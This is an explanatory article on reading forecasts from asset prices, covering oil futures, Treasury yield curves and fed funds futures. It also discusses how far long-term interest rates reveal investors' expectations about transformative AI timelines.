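# Market-Implied Forecasts and AI Timelines: How Much Asset Prices Can Tell

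## How a price is turned into a forecast and scored

A market-implied forecast is an estimate of a future quantity, or of the probability of a future event, that an analyst works out from the price of a traded asset. Central banks routinely track bond prices to estimate the inflation investors expect, and many people treat the price of oil for delivery next year as a prediction of what oil will cost then. Since 2023, some economists have asked whether long-term interest rates show how soon investors expect artificial intelligence to transform the economy.

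They hope to extract an AI timeline, a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. The funder Open Philanthropy calls AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least as large as the industrial revolution. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) counts AI that serves human aims as transformative if it pushes growth in world output above 30% a year, a pace at which the economy doubles in under three years. It also counts AI that does not serve human aims if it causes human extinction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any AI with a large and sustained effect on living standards.

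A timeline is a probability distribution because a single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which Chow and colleagues treat as a benchmark, had a median of 2050, with a 10% chance of arrival before 2030 and a 20% chance after 2100. By 2022 Cotra had moved the median to 2040.

Many AI forecasts already exist, but there are two reasons to look for more in the bond market. The first is that interest rates depend on AI's economic effects, which are a major source of disagreement among forecasters. By autumn 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human-level machine intelligence before 2040 above 95%. But *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the disagreement among experts to the economic effects of highly capable systems and only a little to the pace of progress. The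 second reason is that investors can lose money if they are wrong. The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) argues that markets are worth consulting mainly because they pool the views of many sophisticated people who are "risking money on their convictions". Chow and colleagues argue that if those people expected transformative AI, whether it brought riches or extinction, long-term real interest rates would already be high. Judging that argument requires knowing what besides investors' forecasts affects prices.

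### What each price contains

A futures contract fixes today the price at which two parties will trade something on a later date. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery. The two are related by

futures price = expected spot price − risk premium.

The risk premium is the part of a price that pays investors for bearing risk. Suppose an oil producer wants protection against a slump and agrees to sell a barrel a year ahead for $70, although everyone expects oil to cost $73 by then. The buyer takes on the producer's risk and earns $3 on average. Reading the $70 as a forecast would therefore understate the expected price by $3. The premium can have the opposite sign if oil buyers are more eager for protection than producers. Baumeister and Kilian (2016) estimated the premium to recover the oil price that investors actually expected, and their measure was substantially more accurate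 than the alternatives they compared it with.

Bonds need a little more unpacking. A bond's yield is the annual return that a buyer earns by holding it until it is due. If a US government bond (a Treasury) pays $100 in ten years and costs $67.56 today, its yield is 4%. The buyer could instead have lent the money for a few months at a time and renewed the loan for ten years, earning whatever the short-term interest rate turned out to be. The bond's yield therefore reflects what investors expect short rates to be, plus compensation for locking the money up:

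long yield = average expected short rate + term premium.

Yields of different maturities also give a forward rate, the interest rate that today's prices imply for a future period. If the five-year yield is 4% and the ten-year yield is 4.5%, the implied rate for years six to ten is about 5% a year. Forward rates matter for AI timelines because a technology that investors expect in eight years should affect the rate for years six to ten but have little effect on the five-year yield.

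All of this so far concerns nominal yields, which ignore the loss of purchasing power. Since the late 1990s the US government has also sold inflation-protected bonds, or TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices. Their yields give a market reading of the real yield, the return after inflation. The gap between an ordinary Treasury yield and a TIPS yield of the same maturity is the inflation breakeven. It is tempting to call the breakeven the market's inflation forecast, but Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, break it into three parts:

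breakeven = expected inflation + inflation risk premium − liquidity premium.

The inflation risk premium is extra yield on ordinary bonds that compensates holders for the risk that inflation will reduce their returns. The liquidity premium is extra yield on TIPS, mainly because they are harder to trade than ordinary Treasuries. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4.5% and the matching TIPS yields 2.2%, the breakeven is the difference, 2.3%. If the inflation risk premium is 0.2 points and the liquidity premium is 0.4, investors expect inflation of 2.5% (2.3 − 0.2 + 0.4).

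Both premiums change over time. Kim and colleagues describe an inflation risk premium that was sizeable in the 1970s and 1980s, when investors feared high inflation together with weak growth, and that has since shrunk or turned negative. The liquidity premium was high when TIPS were new, and it jumped again in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 as investors rushed into ordinary Treasuries. A breakeven can therefore fall sharply in a panic even if expected inflation barely changes.

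Economists can't observe the premia directly, so they estimate them with statistical models of the whole set of bond yields, often adding survey forecasts, and different models give different estimates. The problem is worst for the natural rate of interest, written r*, the short-term real interest rate that people expect once temporary shocks have passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, measure it as the average real short rate that investors expect over the five years starting five years ahead, after using a model to remove the premia. They run four such models because they do not trust any one of them. In 2019 Kim and colleagues found that published estimates of the same quantity ranged from 0.5% to 2%.

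### Risk-neutral probability

Premia exist because a dollar is worth more to people at some times than at others. A payment that arrives in a depression, when most investors are poor, does them more good than the same payment in a boom. Economists capture this with the stochastic discount factor, the weight that investors put on money in each possible future. Following Andrews and Farboodi, the price of any asset is

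price = E[M × payoff],

where M is the stochastic discount factor, E stands for the average over all possible futures, and each future counts in proportion to its probability. A bond that is certain to pay one dollar has a price equal to the average of M itself. That is why Andrews and Farboodi looked for beliefs about AI in government bonds. A share price would have mixed changes in M with changes in expected profits.

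The weighting distorts probabilities too. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and money is worth twice as much if it does. A contract that pays $1 if the event occurs will trade in proportion to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and one that pays $1 if it does not will trade in proportion to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The event's share of the total is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. This is its risk-neutral probability, the figure a reader would infer by assuming that investors do not care about risk.

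Going from the price back to the belief is harder, because the reader sees the 18% but not how much money is worth when the event happens. The true probability is 10% if money is worth twice as much then, and about 31% if it is worth half as much.

The distorted figure is better for some purposes. *Optimal Outlooks*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, recommends market-based probabilities to policymakers because they combine how likely an outcome is with how much households would value extra resources in that outcome. An official deciding how much to spend on guarding against a disaster should want both, but someone who wants to know when AI will arrive needs the likelihood by itself.

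In the most extreme AI scenarios, the weight investors give a payoff may fall to zero. As Andrews and Farboodi point out, nobody can spend a payoff after human extinction, and nobody would need one in a world of unlimited plenty. A contract that paid only in those scenarios would be worth nothing however probable they were, so its price could not reveal their probability. An analyst would have to infer it from the price of ordinary long-term bonds, which should be cheaper if there is a real chance that their payoff will be useless.

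### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared forecast error. Squaring gives large misses more weight. Three errors of $10 give an RMSE of $10, while errors of $5, $5 and $20, which also average $10, give about $12.20.

An RMSE means little without a benchmark, because some things are harder to predict than others. The standard benchmark is the no-change forecast, which predicts that a future value will equal today's. Dividing a forecast's RMSE by that of the no-change forecast gives a ratio. A ratio of 0.9 means the forecast's typical error is 10% smaller than the no-change forecast's, and a ratio above 1 means the no-change forecast was more accurate. *Forecasting the Price of Oil* (Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson, 2011) applies this standard to both futures prices and surveys of forecasters. The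 test should also be out of sample, meaning each forecast uses only data from before the period it predicts. Alquist and Kilian (2010) scored their oil forecasts this way over 1991 to 2007.

Bias, unlike RMSE, is the average error with its sign kept, so overshoots and undershoots cancel. Suppose oil stays at $60 for two years, while the futures market points to $70 for the first year and $50 for the second. The average error is zero, so the forecasts are unbiased, yet their RMSE is $10 and a no-change forecast would have been perfect. Alquist and Kilian's *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* uses a model of the oil market to make the general point. Under certain conditions, theory supports the belief that futures prices are unbiased, but not that they predict well as measured by squared error.

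Economists often test for bias with a regression:

realised change = a + b × (change that the market implied) + error.

If oil costs $60 and the one-year futures price is $66, the implied change is $6. When the actual change is regressed on the implied change, an unbiased forecast has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1, so an implied rise of $6 is followed, on average, by an actual rise of $6. A slope of 0.5 means that prices move, on average, half as far as the market implied. A slope of 0 means that the implied change does not help predict the actual one, and a negative slope means that prices tend to move in the opposite direction. The regression uses changes instead of price levels because most prices do not move far in a month, so any forecast close to today's price will look accurate when compared with next month's.

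A slope below 1 does not show that investors forecast badly, because a varying risk premium can also lower it. A constant premium only shifts a. But if the premium varies from month to month, independently of what investors expect, it adds noise to the implied change and lowers the slope. When the premium varies as much as the expected change does, the slope is one half even if every investor forecasts perfectly well.

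Timing can also distort comparisons between markets and experts. A price updates all day, while a survey may take weeks to collect and publish. If a researcher compares the futures price on the day of publication with answers that experts gave three weeks earlier, the market has the benefit of three more weeks of news. The error can also put the market at a disadvantage. Christensen and Rudebusch note that estimates of r* from economic data often rely on output and inflation figures that statisticians revised long afterwards, whereas estimates from bond prices use only what was available on the day. A fair comparison holds both sides to the same information date. With AI the gap can be very large. Comparing a timeline from 2020 with a bond yield from 2026, for example, would give the market six more years of news, including the release of ChatGPT and everything since.

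None of these scores can yet apply to an AI timeline drawn from prices, since the event has not happened and may not happen for years. The track record for price-based forecasts has to come from forecasts whose outcomes can already be checked, such as those for oil prices, interest rates and inflation.

### From price to belief, and from belief to outcome

A price is informative about the future only if investors' beliefs can be recovered from it and those beliefs are correct. Premia and the stochastic discount factor make the beliefs harder to recover, and surprise, ignorance and collective error can make them wrong.

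Removing the risk premium from a price can give a better estimate of what investors believed but a worse forecast of what happened. In late October 2019, raw prices of contracts on the Federal Reserve's policy rate pointed to a cut around the middle of 2020. Quinn, in *OIS, Fed Funds Futures Overstated Cut Chances*, reported a calculation by Stefania D'Amico, an economist at the Chicago Fed, who put the risk premium in those prices at minus 2 to 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for each month ahead. Over eight months that adds up to most of a standard quarter-point cut, and once D'Amico removed it, no cut was left. Investors had apparently expected the Fed to leave its rate unchanged. But in March 2020, after the pandemic arrived, the Fed cut the rate to nearly zero, so the raw prices had given the better forecast.

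In the AI debate, it is easy to confuse inferring a forecast from a price with judging whether that forecast is right. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in an online post in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that span or markets were badly underestimating it. Both conclusions assume that low rates meant investors did not expect transformative AI, and they differ on whether investors were right.

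Even with a long record of prices and outcomes, it can be impossible to tell which step failed. Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the idea of efficient markets, defined an efficient market as one whose prices fully reflect all available information. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991), he conceded that this strict version is surely false, since information and trading cost money, and preferred a looser one in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would be unprofitable. A greater difficulty is that testing whether prices reflect information properly requires a model of what proper prices would be, including how much investors should charge for risk. Every test of efficiency therefore also tests that model, and a failed test may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint hypothesis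 problem. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, rate it at least as important as the definition of efficiency.

Fama thought the research was useful despite the problem, because the tests had taught economists a great deal about how returns behave. He also thought the problem least affected event studies, which compare price changes around chosen news dates with price changes at other times. If a price jumps within minutes of an announcement, the conclusion that investors noticed depends very little on the model of risk.

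Andrews and Farboodi found that US bond yields fell around the release of major AI models. In the simplest model of bond prices, that means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction. In the thetwocents post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that the same fall may reflect expectations of faster growth, which would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer to hold.

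## Oil futures against expert forecasts and the no-change forecast

The oil market has a long record of forecasts that anyone can check. Crude oil futures have traded in New York since 1983, and professional forecasters publish predictions of the price of crude.

On any trading day, oil futures have a separate price for delivery in each of many coming months, and together these prices form the futures curve. Taking each price as the spot price that investors expect on that date gives a forecast for every maturity. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses the curve this way. Its *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, December 2025* (2025) averages futures prices over the ten working days to 26 November 2025, which gives a price for Brent crude, the main international benchmark, of $62.50 a barrel in 2026, $62.60 in 2027 and $64 in 2028.

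### Why the curve bends

Demand for protection can keep a futures price away from the expected price. Storage also affects futures prices, by limiting how steeply the curve can rise. Suppose a barrel costs $60 today and storing it for a year costs $4, including interest on the purchase money. If the one-year futures price were $67, a trader could buy a barrel, store it, sell it forward and earn $3 without risk. Enough traders would do this to close the gap, so the futures price can't stay more than about $4 above the spot price, even if people expect a larger rise.

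If traders come to believe that oil will cost $75 next year, they buy barrels to store, which pushes today's price up to about $71. The gap between the two prices is still $4 because today's price already reflects most of the news. This is one reason the no-change forecast is hard to beat.

Nothing similar stops the curve from sloping down, since nobody can bring next year's oil back to today. Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026), in *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, describe what happens when inventories run low. Having oil in hand then has a value of its own, which economists call the convenience yield. A refinery with full tanks, for example, can keep running if a delivery fails. Buyers pay extra for oil they can have now, and the spot price rises above the futures price. Traders call a downward-sloping curve backwardation and an upward-sloping one contango. With both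 forces included,

futures price = spot price + cost of storage and interest − convenience yield.

Alquist and Kilian built this mechanism into their model of the oil market. When buyers in the model grow more worried about future shortages, they stock up, and the spot price jumps above the futures price before gradually falling back. The slope of the futures curve therefore indicates how worried buyers are. Between 1989 and 2003, this measure had an 81% correlation with a separate estimate of precautionary oil buying that used no futures data.

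### The record from 1991 to 2007

To score the market's forecasts, Alquist and Kilian took the daily New York futures price closest to the last trading day of each month and compared it with the spot price of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the US benchmark, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months later. The evaluation period ran from January 1991 to February 2007. They also scored the average forecast from Consensus Economics, a British company that surveys private firms. Its panel began with more than 100 firms and later shrank to about 70.

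Alquist and Kilian published mean squared errors. The table gives their square roots.

| Months ahead | RMSE of no-change forecast | Futures, ratio to no-change | Consensus Economics, ratio to no-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.65 | 1.01 | – |
| 3 | $4.42 | 0.98 | 1.25 |
| 6 | $5.84 | 1.03 | – |
| 9 | $6.82 | 1.08 | – |
| 12 | $8.12 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The futures price was slightly less accurate than the no-change forecast at every horizon except three months, but the differences were not statistically significant. The experts did much worse. A year ahead, their typical error was about $10.40, compared with $8.80 for futures. They predicted the direction of the price change correctly 51.5% of the time, about the same as chance.

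Part of the explanation is that oil became more expensive over the period. A year after each forecast, the price was on average $2.54 higher than the no-change forecast, $4.01 higher than the futures price and $4.81 higher than the survey. On average, futures traders and surveyed firms both expected the price to fall, and the firms expected a bigger fall.

The survey's timing can't explain much of why the experts did worse. If firms answered a few weeks before the end of the month, they had less news than the market. But extending the horizon from nine to twelve months raised the RMSE of the no-change forecast by only 19%, while the survey's RMSE was 28% higher than the no-change forecast's. Any firm in the panel could have used the futures price as its forecast for free. Alquist and Kilian concluded that the firms did not rely on futures prices alone, and in this period the firms' own judgment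 made their forecasts worse.

Alquist and Kilian later worked with Robert Vigfusson of the Federal Reserve to test more forecasters, including the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). They found that only the EIA's forecast for the next quarter improved significantly on the no-change forecast. None of the surveys did so a year ahead. Futures did a little better than before, with a modest gain at twelve months, but small changes to the sample period or the horizon affected the result.

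Some simple rules performed better. Recent price changes for industrial raw materials other than oil helped predict oil prices, cutting the mean squared error by as much as 22% at three months, or the root mean squared error by about 12%. For forecasts several years ahead, adding the inflation that surveys expected to today's price beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin. This rule amounts to forecasting no change in the real price of oil.

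### What newer data changed

Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*, dispute the view that futures are of little use, partly by changing which price goes into the forecast. Economists who study the real price of oil usually want to predict its monthly average, and they had usually built their forecasts from monthly average futures prices too. Ellwanger and Snudden instead used the futures price on the last trading day of the month. One month ahead, their forecast's mean squared error was 40% lower than the no-change forecast's, an RMSE ratio of about 0.77. The gains stayed statistically significant up to twelve months ahead.

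For example, suppose oil climbs steadily from $60 to $70 during March, so that its March average is $65. A no-change forecast based on the average would be $65 for April, although oil already costs $70. A forecast based on the last price in March would be $70.

The 40% gain is about what an up-to-date spot price would deliver by itself, without any foresight from the futures market. If daily price changes were completely unpredictable, replacing the monthly average with the last price of the month would cut the mean squared error by about 46% one month ahead, 12% three months ahead and 3% a year ahead. In earlier work, Ellwanger and Snudden improved the no-change forecast by using end-of-month spot prices. Alquist and Kilian used end-of-month prices for both their forecasts and the outcomes, so futures had no advantage from more recent prices over their no-change forecast.

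Ellwanger and Snudden provide stronger evidence for the market. They found that when the evaluation period runs past 2014, futures prices predict oil prices significantly better than the no-change forecast at horizons of one to five years, regardless of how the forecast is built. They note that trading in oil futures grew over the same years.

Haag and colleagues at the Federal Reserve looked at when the advantage appears. They sorted monthly futures prices for 12 commodities since 2005 by how far they were from the spot price. They left out months when the two were within 5% of each other, because the futures price and the no-change forecast are then nearly the same. The table shows their RMSE ratios for oil one year ahead.

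| One-year futures price compared with spot | Brent | WTI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 15% below | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| 5% to 15% below | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 5% to 15% above | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| At least 15% above | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A moderate slope in the futures curve adds little to forecasts of the spot price, but a steep one has been a good guide, especially when the curve slopes down. This fits the model in which worried buyers push up the spot price, which later falls back. But the impressive ratios probably rest on few separate events, because a new year-ahead forecast begins every month and one crisis can supply a dozen overlapping observations. Futures prices also made larger errors when the curve was steep, since steep curves tend to appear during wars and supply shocks, but the no-change forecast did even worse.

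### Contracts beyond two years

The New York exchange introduced a seven-year oil contract in 1999, and officials began to cite long-dated futures prices as evidence about the future cost of oil. In 2004 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, referred to the six-year contract. Alquist and Kilian found that trading volume fell sharply at longer maturities, and that contracts beyond one year barely traded even in the last years of their data. People in the oil industry told them that a single trader signing a couple of contracts could move a long-dated price by several dollars in a day, and that oil companies did not rely on these prices. They therefore did not evaluate forecasts beyond twelve months. Alquist and colleagues did test longer horizons, and found that futures were clearly worse than the no-change forecast.

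Ellwanger and Snudden found the reverse, and their gains were strongest beyond two years. However, regular prices for the three-year contract begin only in March 2006 and for the five-year contract in August 2007. Their sample ends in January 2021, so it contains fewer than three separate five-year periods for the five-year contract. The advantage of futures became significant only in samples that run past 2014, when oil prices began to collapse, which suggests that much of the evidence comes from that one fall. Markets may have become better at forecasting five years ahead, but the record is too short to tell.

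Expert forecasts at these horizons are hard to find. The EIA's monthly outlook stops at the end of the current or next calendar year. Oil companies forecast prices 15 to 20 years ahead when they plan investments, but they keep those forecasts private, so outsiders can't score them.

### Correcting the curve

If investors' forecasts are better than raw futures prices, removing the risk premium should improve accuracy. But economists have many estimates of the premium, and each one turns the same futures price into a different expectation. *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2016) proposes choosing the estimate that makes the corrected futures price most accurate. This is because, if investors make the best possible use of their information, their expectation has a smaller mean squared error than any other forecast based on that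 information. For oil, the best estimate came from a model by James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu, which infers the premium from how contracts of different maturities move together. Futures prices corrected with this model were more accurate than the no-change forecast.

This method assumes that investors forecast well, so it can't also test whether they do, which is the joint hypothesis problem again. The method also needs many outcomes to compare with the corrected prices. There are none for AI timelines, so an analyst must choose a model of the premium on other grounds.

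A simpler correction is to estimate the bias by regressing past actual price changes on the changes implied by futures, and then adjust new forecasts for it. Alquist and Kilian tried this, updating the estimates every month. Six months ahead, the corrected forecast had an RMSE 23% higher than the no-change forecast, compared with 3% higher for the uncorrected futures price. With so few years of data, the errors in estimating the bias did more harm than the bias itself.

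The bias has also changed over time. Between 1990 and 2007, the slope of the regression for WTI one year ahead was 0.73, so prices moved less than the curve implied. Ellwanger and Snudden, using data back to 1986, also estimated slopes between zero and one. But Haag and colleagues, using data since 2005, estimated slopes of 1.46 for WTI and 1.97 for Brent, so prices moved further than the curve implied. Using the old slope to shrink the market's forecast price changes would have made them even smaller in years when they were already too small.

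### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Futures predicted the 2025 Brent price better than the no-change forecast did. In the ten working days to 20 November 2024, the futures curve implied an average price of $71.80 for 2025, according to the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, December 2024* (2024). Brent was then trading at about $75. The actual 2025 average was $69.04, according to Rigzone's *EIA Sees Brent Price Dropping in 2026, 2027* (2026), so the futures price missed by less than $3 and the no-change forecast by about $6.

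A year later the futures curve implied $62.50 for 2026, slightly below the November 2025 average of $64. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2025), published on 9 December, forecast $55 because the agency expected production to exceed consumption and oil inventories to grow by more than 2 million barrels a day.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's oil, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026). The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published on 10 November, put Brent's 2026 average price at $97, combining ten months of actual prices with a forecast for the last two.

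| Forecast of the 2026 average Brent price | Forecast | Shortfall against $97 |
|---|---|---|
| Futures, November 2024 | $70.10 | $26.90 |
| No change from November 2025 | $64.00 | $33.00 |
| Futures, November 2025 | $62.50 | $34.50 |
| EIA, December 2025 | $55.00 | $42.00 |
| EIA, March 2026, after the war began | $79.00 | $18.00 |

The forecasts from late 2025 rank in the same order as those from 1991 to 2007, with the no-change forecast slightly more accurate than futures and the experts least accurate. One year is weak evidence for that ranking, because any forecaster who expected higher prices for the wrong reasons would have done better. The futures curve from November 2024 was more accurate than the one from November 2025, even though traders in 2025 had a year's more information.

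The low futures price also does not prove that traders had overlooked the risk of war. If in November 2025 they saw a 5% chance of a war that would raise the average 2026 price by $35, that would have added only $1.75 to the futures price, before any risk premium. Nobody could have detected that in a price of $62.50. Similarly, if investors think transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving during the life of a bond, the bond's price will move by only about 5% as much as it would if they were certain, again ignoring risk premia.

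Even after the war began, forecasters underestimated its effects. According to the ECB (2026), futures prices on 11 March 2026 implied that the quarterly average oil price would peak at around $90 in the second quarter and then decline. A day earlier, the EIA (2026) had forecast the $79 average shown in the table. Brent averaged $124 in October after three months of rising prices, then fell below $100 on 4 November as more oil got through.

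Haag and colleagues wrote their note during the argument over whether futures traders had been too relaxed about the strait. Their finding that steeply downward-sloping futures curves predict well would support the traders. But the year-ahead forecasts they scored were all made by July 2025, before the war. The first year-ahead forecasts from wartime curves can't be scored until March 2027.

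## Yield curves as forecasts of interest rates and recessions

Investors trade US Treasuries heavily even at maturities of ten years and more, whereas long-dated oil prices can be based on only a few trades. Economists also have monthly Treasury yields going back to the early 1950s. The yield curve, which plots these yields against maturity, is the most thoroughly tested set of market-implied forecasts in economics.

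### From yields to forecasts

Suppose the one-year yield is 3% and the two-year yield is 4%. An investor can borrow $100 for one year and lend it for two. After a year the investor repays $103, and a year later receives $108.16. In effect, the investor has agreed today to lend $103 a year from now for a return of about 5%. That 5% is the forward rate for the second year. A quicker way to get nearly the same number is

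forward rate = (2 × 4% − 1 × 3%) / 1 = 5%.

The same formula works for any pair of maturities. Each yield is multiplied by its number of years, and the difference between the two products is divided by the gap between the maturities.

Under the strong form of the expectations hypothesis, a forward rate of 5% for next year means that investors expect the one-year rate to be 5% then. Gürkaynak and Wright (2012), in *Macroeconomics and the Term Structure*, explain that hardly anyone defends this version because the yield curve slopes upwards on average, so investors would have to expect interest rates to keep rising indefinitely. The weak form, which economists test, allows each maturity to have a constant term premium. If the premium for the second year is always 0.5 points, then a forward rate of 5% means that investors expect 4.5%, and a rise in the forward rate to 6% means that they now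 expect 5.5%.

Reading forecasts from the yield curve depends heavily on the term premium being constant. Between June 2004 and June 2005 the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from 1% to 3%, yet the ten-year yield fell from 4.97% to 4.07%, and forward rates for the distant future fell by about 1.75 percentage points. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, called the behaviour of bond markets a conundrum. Under the expectations hypothesis, investors must have cut their forecasts of distant inflation or distant real interest rates by about 1.75 points within a year. Alternatively, the term premium may have fallen while investors' forecasts barely moved.

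### The classic tests

In 1987 Eugene Fama and Robert Bliss regressed the change in the one-year rate over the following year on the gap between the forward rate and the current one-year rate. If forward rates were unbiased forecasts, the slope would be 1, but Fama and Bliss estimated 0.09 for 1964 to 1984. Cochrane and Piazzesi (2004), in *Appendix to "Bond Risk Premia"*, reran the regression with data up to 2003 and got 0.01, so the gap had almost no value for predicting how the rate would change over the next year.

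Forward rates forecast interest rates better over longer horizons. *Term-Structure Forecasts of Interest Rates, Inflation, and Real Returns* (Fama, 1990) cites earlier evidence that forward rates explained 8% of the variance of changes in the one-year rate two years ahead, 24% three years ahead and 48% four years ahead. Fama and Bliss attributed this to interest rates drifting slowly back towards their average. When rates are unusually low, it is fairly safe to forecast that they will be higher in four years, but not that they will be higher next year.

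In *Yield Spreads and Interest Rate Movements* (1989; journal version 1991), Campbell and Shiller studied what happened after increases in the yield spread, the gap between a long yield and a short one. They tested almost every pair of maturities between one month and ten years, using data from 1952 to 1987.

One of their tests regresses the actual change in the long yield on the change it should show if investors expect the same return from long and short bonds. Suppose the ten-year yield is 4% and the three-month yield is 3%. Over the next three months, the ten-year bond pays about a quarter of a point more interest than the three-month bill. For the expected returns to be equal, investors must expect the ten-year bond's price to fall by a quarter of a point, which means its yield would rise by roughly 0.026 points.

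Their other test follows the short rate over the bond's whole life. In the same example, the three-month rate should average 4% over the next ten years, one point above today's level. This short-rate test regresses the actual average rise on the spread.

If the expectations hypothesis holds, the slope in both tests is 1. Gürkaynak and Wright repeated the tests with data from 1971 to 2009. The table shows their results for three bonds, with the three-month rate as the short rate.

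| Bond maturity | Long-yield test, 1952–87 | Long-yield test, 1971–2009 | Short-rate test, 1952–87 | Short-rate test, 1971–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −1.69 | −1.56 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 4 years | −2.21 | −1.90 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 10 years | −4.30 | −3.21 | 1.22 | 0.63 |

The long-yield test gives the wrong sign. In the example, the ten-year yield should have risen by 0.026 points over the quarter, but a slope of −4.30 means that it fell by about 0.11 points on average. The short-rate test has the right sign everywhere, and its slope is close to 1 for bonds of four years or more in the older data. So a steep curve was a poor guide to the direction of long yields but a fair guide to the average short rate over many years.

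The good long-horizon results rest on little data. Thirty-five years contain only three and a half separate ten-year periods, and the usual measures of uncertainty are unreliable when observations overlap that much. Campbell and Shiller therefore simulated 1,000 artificial histories in which the hypothesis was true. When they compared the ten-year bond with the one-month rate, the slope in the real data was −5.02, and only 29 of the simulated histories had a lower slope. The hypothesis therefore probably didn't fail the long-yield test just because the sample was short. In the short-rate test at ten years, the data are consistent with the hypothesis, but also with quite a few others.

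Gürkaynak and Wright also cite work that found much weaker evidence against the hypothesis outside the United States, and support for it in US data from before the Fed opened in 1914. It seems to hold best when people had little reason to worry about long-run inflation, as under the gold standard or in Germany and Switzerland in the 1970s.

### How a varying premium produces the failures

Go back to the one-year yield of 3% and the two-year yield of 4%. An investor buys the two-year bond and sells it after a year. If the one-year rate has risen to 5% by then, the price of the bond is low, and the investor earns 3% over the year, the same as on a one-year bond. If the one-year rate has stayed at 3%, the investor earns about 5%, two points more. The two-point gap between the forward rate and the spot rate has to go somewhere:

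forward rate − current rate = expected rise in the rate + expected extra return on the longer bond.

Under the expectations hypothesis, the extra return investors earn for holding longer bonds is constant, so the gap changes only when the expected rise in rates changes. Cochrane and Piazzesi found instead that a gap one point wider preceded a rise of 0.01 points in the one-year rate and an extra return of 0.99 points on the two-year bond. Nearly all the variation in the gap was variation in the extra return.

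The negative slopes have a related cause. Suppose investors become nervous about holding ten-year bonds, and the term premium rises by half a point. The ten-year yield rises and the spread widens, even though forecasts of short rates haven't changed. As investors calm down, the yield falls back. In a regression on many such episodes, wide spreads precede falling long yields, as in the long-yield test.

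Campbell and Shiller compared the actual spread with the spread that the expectations hypothesis would justify, given how interest rates had behaved. The two moved closely together, but the justified spread varied only about half as much. A premium that varied randomly would have weakened the link between the two spreads, so Campbell and Shiller did not accept it as the whole explanation. They saw two explanations that fit. Investors may demand a larger premium when they expect short rates to rise, or they may have expected jumps and drops in short rates to fade sooner than they did. Prices and outcomes alone can't separate these explanations. This is the joint hypothesis problem, and it remains even with 35 years of clean monthly data.

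Gürkaynak and Wright describe evidence for the second explanation, that investors' expectations were wrong. In 1989 Kenneth Froot compared forward rates with interest rate surveys and found that the two agreed closely for long-term rates. If investors believed roughly what the surveyed forecasters did, the curve's errors at long maturities came largely from mistaken expectations.

Fama showed that the two parts of a nominal interest rate, expected inflation and the expected real return, tended to move in opposite directions. When the gap between the five-year and one-year yields was a point wider, inflation rose by 1.30 points over the next year, and the real return on one-year bonds fell by 1.12 points. The net effect on the one-year rate was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The curve therefore helped predict inflation and real returns separately, but gave almost no information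 about the nominal rate. This is one reason people who use the curve to study growth or AI mostly look at real yields.

### Federal funds futures

Contracts on the Fed's policy rate can have the same problems, even though they run for months instead of years. A federal funds future settles on the average federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Fed targets, over a given month. If the contract fixes 5.25% and the rate turns out to be 5%, the buyer earns the difference, so the buyer's profit equals the amount by which the contract overstated the rate.

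*Futures prices as risk-adjusted forecasts of monetary policy* (Piazzesi and Swanson, 2008) measured those profits from October 1988 to December 2005. Contracts one month ahead overstated the rate by 3 basis points on average, and contracts six months ahead by 31. Buyers' annualized profits were 35 to 61 basis points. The federal funds rate fell from above 8% to about 4% over those years, so some of the profit may have been luck, but luck less easily explains the pattern within the period. Profits were three to five times larger in recessions. Employment growth and the futures rate together explained 39% of the variation in profits on contracts six months ahead, and traders could have known both at the time.

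These errors were worst just before recessions, when forecasts mattered most. Futures prices still implied high rates even though the Fed had already begun to cut. Fed staff used to subtract a fixed one basis point per month to allow for the premium. This made forecasts more accurate in December 2000, before a year of rate cuts, but less accurate in December 1993, before a year of rises. Piazzesi and Swanson instead let the adjustment depend on employment growth, so it is larger when the economy is weak.

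They also identified who was paying the premium. Banks use interest rate futures to hedge their lending, and the traders on the other side, who were not hedging, held large positions in the right direction shortly before they made big profits. It looks like the banks were paying for insurance, but the traders may instead have been better informed and seen a downturn coming before the rest of the market did. Piazzesi and Swanson leave the question open. The premium can also be negative, as the Chicago Fed estimated it was in October 2019.

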